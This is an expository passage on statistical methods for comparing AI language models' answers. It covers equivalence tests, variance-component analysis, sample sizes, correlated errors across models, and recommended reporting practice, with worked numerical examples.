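In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a limit, the largest difference between two models that would not matter. The researcher then estimates the difference and checks whether its confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that limit.

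Suppose two models are 0.3 map units apart on the self-expression axis, with a standard error of 0.2. The 90% confidence interval is 0.3 ± 1.645 × 0.2, which runs from −0.03 to 0.63. If differences below 1.0 don't matter, the whole interval is within the limits of −1.0 to 1.0 and the models count as equivalent. If the limit is 0.5 instead, the same interval extends past it and the question stays undecided.

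The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One tests whether the difference is above the lower limit, and the other tests whether it is below the upper limit. An ordinary test for a difference uses the 95% interval. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes five patterns that can arise when researchers use both kinds of test. The invented examples below use a limit of 0.5.

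| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.26 | equivalent, no difference detected |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.38 | equivalent, but detectably different |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.69 | −0.03 to 0.63 | undecided |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.99 | 0.27 to 0.93 | different, perhaps by too little to matter |
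| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.81 to 1.59 | 0.87 to 1.53 | different by enough to matter |

These examples use one axis, where a difference can be positive or negative. The straight-line distance between two dots on the map can't be negative, so noise tends to increase it. If two models had the same true position and the measured difference between them had a standard error of 0.2 on each axis, their dots would be 0.25 units apart on average.

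Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, applied an equivalence test to AI models. They had 47 people rate how far ten models' answers to 62 questions departed from expert-approved reference answers, from 0% (a perfect match) to 100%. Eight of the models averaged between 77.6% and 80.5%, and an ordinary test found no significant difference among them. All 28 pairs of these eight models counted as equivalent when the equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 5 percentage points, and 24 did when the limit was 3 points.

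The equivalence result implies that some of the eight models differ. Llama and DeepSeek are 2.9 points apart, and the interval around that gap stays below 5 only if the standard error is less than about 1.3 points (2.1/1.645). The gap is then more than twice its standard error, so an ordinary test of this pair alone would find a significant difference. The overall test probably failed to detect this difference because it treated the models' scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, although every model had answered the same ones.

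As with distances from countries, equivalent scores don't mean similar answers.

### Choosing the limit from the use

Researchers should choose the limit before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they want. They should base it on which differences matter in practice. For example, patients with back pain mark its intensity on a 100-millimeter line. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimeters as the smallest difference that matters, because that is when patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same. An equivalent limit for AI models would be the smallest difference that users notice or act on.

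The same difference can matter to one user and not to another. For someone in Jordan choosing among models that all lie about 4 map units away, a difference of 0.5 changes little. Moving a model 0.5 units directly toward this person would leave it 3.5 units away, and moving it 0.5 units sideways would leave it 4.03 units away. This person could reasonably treat models within 0.5 units of each other as alike.

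A firm choosing between two models for one task may need a much stricter limit, which it can set in terms of that task. Suppose it sends 10,000 replies a month to people asking for advice about family conflicts. If one model tells people to put their parents' wishes first 2 percentage points more often than the other, using that model would mean 200 more replies a month with that advice. The firm might consider this difference important even if the two models are close together on the cultural map.

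Halving the limit quadruples the number of replies needed. If each model gives that advice about half the time and the test finds no difference at all, the firm needs about 135 replies from each model to rule out a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 3,400 to rule out a difference of 2 points.

Researchers sometimes find no practical basis for a limit. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 43 countries, had no comparable earlier data, so it used 0.1 standard deviations as the smallest change of interest. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations, and also reported results for limits of 5 and 7.

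An equivalence limit expressed in standard deviations depends on the reference population. On the cultural map's self-expression axis, 0.2 standard deviations is about 0.36 units using the countries' standard deviation, as estimated earlier, but only 0.07 units using that of the six neighboring models in the earlier comparison of axes. Two models 0.2 units apart could count as equivalent by the first limit but not by the second.

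Researchers can also report the smallest limit that their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For the two example models 0.3 units apart, that limit is 0.63, which readers can compare with the difference that matters to them. But even very noisy data support some limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore uses such limits only to rule out larger effects, and calls a result inconclusive if the limit is too large to be useful.

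To call a group of models alike, a researcher has to show that every pair is within the limit. The most distant pair therefore decides the result. A small average distance isn't enough, because the average can be small even when one model differs greatly from the rest.

### Splitting answers into their parts

Two models can have equivalent averages and still disagree on particular questions. An analysis of variance components can reveal this by dividing each answer into parts:

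answer = overall average + model + item + wording + model × item + repetition

The model part is how much higher or lower a model answers than other models across all items. The item and wording parts are shifts that all models share. The model × item part, or interaction, is how far a model's answer to one item differs from what its general tendency would predict. The repetition part is how much a model's answer changes when someone asks the same question again.

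If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and the share due to models is

share = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(item) + σ²(wording) + σ²(model × item) + σ²(repetition)]

In the invented example below, two groups of three models rate how justifiable three actions are. Each model always gives the same answer to a question, and each question has only one wording.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
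|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Euthanasia | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Bribery | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

On every item, the answers within each group are three consecutive numbers, so a user who asked one question would see as much variety among A, B and C as among D, E and F. In both groups, 90% of the variance in the nine answers comes from the items. The other 10% comes entirely from the interaction between models and items for A, B and C, and entirely from differences between the models' averages for D, E and F. Comparing only averages would make A, B and C look identical.

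A small share of variance due to models is therefore not enough to show that models are alike, because the share also depends on how much the items' averages differ. If all three items had the same average, models would account for 100% of the variance among D, E and F instead of 10%, even though the models would differ from each other by the same amount.

Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that a study that asks each question only once can't separate the interaction from chance. Model A's 4 on euthanasia could be a settled view or a random draw, and only asking the question repeatedly would show which.

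In the worldview survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, how much the models differed depended on the item. The eight models agreed on about half of the 119 positions and disagreed mainly on a few subjects, such as whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism. An overall similarity score would combine the widespread agreement with these few sharp differences.

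Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from seven developers score 1,946 conference calls between companies and financial analysts on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and integrity. They then split the variance in the scores into components. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that all the models picked up. Another 33% came from some models consistently giving higher scores than others. The remaining 32% combined noise with models' different reactions to particular calls.

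The balance varied widely between measures. Differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% for integrity.

### How many items, wordings and repetitions?

The variance components also show how to make a comparison more precise. Anand derives the error in a model's average score when AI judges rate its answers. For a survey, wordings can take the place of judges:

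error = σ²(model × item)/I + σ²(model × wording)/W + σ²(repetition)/(I × W × R)

Here, I is the number of items, W the number of wordings and R the number of repetitions. The model × wording part covers wordings that affect some models more than others. Comparing models cancels out shifts that they all share. The smallest difference between two models that a study can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error).

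Suppose the variances are 4 for model × item, 0.5 for model × wording and 2 for repetition:

| Items | Wordings | Repetitions | Error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.9 points |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.1 points |

Asking every question 100 times barely helps, while asking it in ten different wordings helps considerably and takes a tenth as many answers. The model × item part counts as error only if the ten items represent a larger set of questions, so someone interested in only these ten can leave it out.

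Averaging within one study can't remove the effects of every choice. According to Messing, it reduces the variation from items, wordings and repetitions, but researchers should show separately how the result changes with the temperature, the model or the scoring method.

Anand calculated the smallest detectable difference between AI systems when an AI judge scores them from 0 to 5. With 30 items and one judge, it ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across four sets of questions. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. Anand's general scoring instructions were less precise than the only benchmark-specific instructions he tested, so the gap between detectable and published differences may be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, many published differences between systems seem to be smaller than the resolution of the tests used to measure them.

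### Which models stand for all models?

A small sample of models gives only a rough estimate of how much models in general differ. The ten models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map have a horizontal standard deviation of about 1.5 units. If they were a random sample from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of all models would run from 1.0 to 2.7. The countries' estimated standard deviation of 1.8 is inside that interval, so ten models are too few to tell whether models are more or less spread out than countries.

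The ten models aren't a random sample either, since three are versions of Qwen2.5 and two are versions of GPT-4o. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so adding a second one provides less information than adding a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so a sample of leading models may look more alike than a broader one.

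Correlated answers reduce the number of independent opinions in a group. If k models' errors correlate at r on average, the group is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The same measure for human annotators was 5.8.

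Kohli's result is direct evidence that models make the same mistakes. Because of such correlations, agreement among nine models is much weaker evidence that models in general hold some view than nine independent confirmations would be. Kohli's figure is for errors in reasoning, though, and the correlation for answers about values could be higher or lower.

One or two unusual models can also produce most of the measured variation among models. In Aledhari and colleagues' study, models accounted for 52% of the variance in average scores. Claude and Gemini matched the reference answers far better than the other eight models, and the gap between these two groups accounts for more than 99% of the variation among the ten models' averages. The study's test statistic implies that models account for only about 2% of the variance among the other eight alone. A researcher who left out Claude and Gemini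 would have concluded that the choice of model hardly matters.

What counts as a separate model also matters. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt setups. On one benchmark, the prompt setups accounted for 56% of the variance between systems.

Using one model per company prevents a company with many products from dominating the sample, but it hides differences between that company's models. Researchers can instead report differences within and between companies separately. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say their models are "not independent draws". They report how many models agree and how each one changes under different prompts.

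### What a study should report

Many papers leave out the information needed to assess their comparisons. Anand examined papers that use an AI judge to compare AI systems, and found that only about one in five stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty.

Even repeated runs can mislead. In Anand's first attempt, the service that connected him to the models stored earlier replies and returned them instead of new ones, so 99.8% of the repeated answers were exact copies. If he hadn't noticed, the judges would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

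Nguyen and Ahmad recommend publishing a confidence region with every map position, fixing the prompts in advance and testing at least one alternative. They also recommend excluding items with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's cultural position. That rule can also remove items on which models agree closely, so in a test of whether models are alike, it could make them look more different than they are.

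| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The largest difference that would not matter, chosen in advance, and the use that justifies it | Choosing a limit to fit the desired verdict |
| A confidence interval for each difference, and the smallest detectable difference | Mistaking a lack of data for sameness |
| A human or null comparison, measured in the same way as the models | Treating ordinary agreement as a peculiarity of AI |
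| Each model's answers to every item, including refusals | Missing differences that cancel out or disappear with the missing answers |
| Results for several wordings and orders of the answer options | Mistaking the effect of a prompt for a model's outlook |
| The temperature, the number of repetitions and any storing of replies | Mistaking copied answers for stable ones |
| Each model's version and developer, and how the researchers chose it | Counting one company's products as independent evidence |
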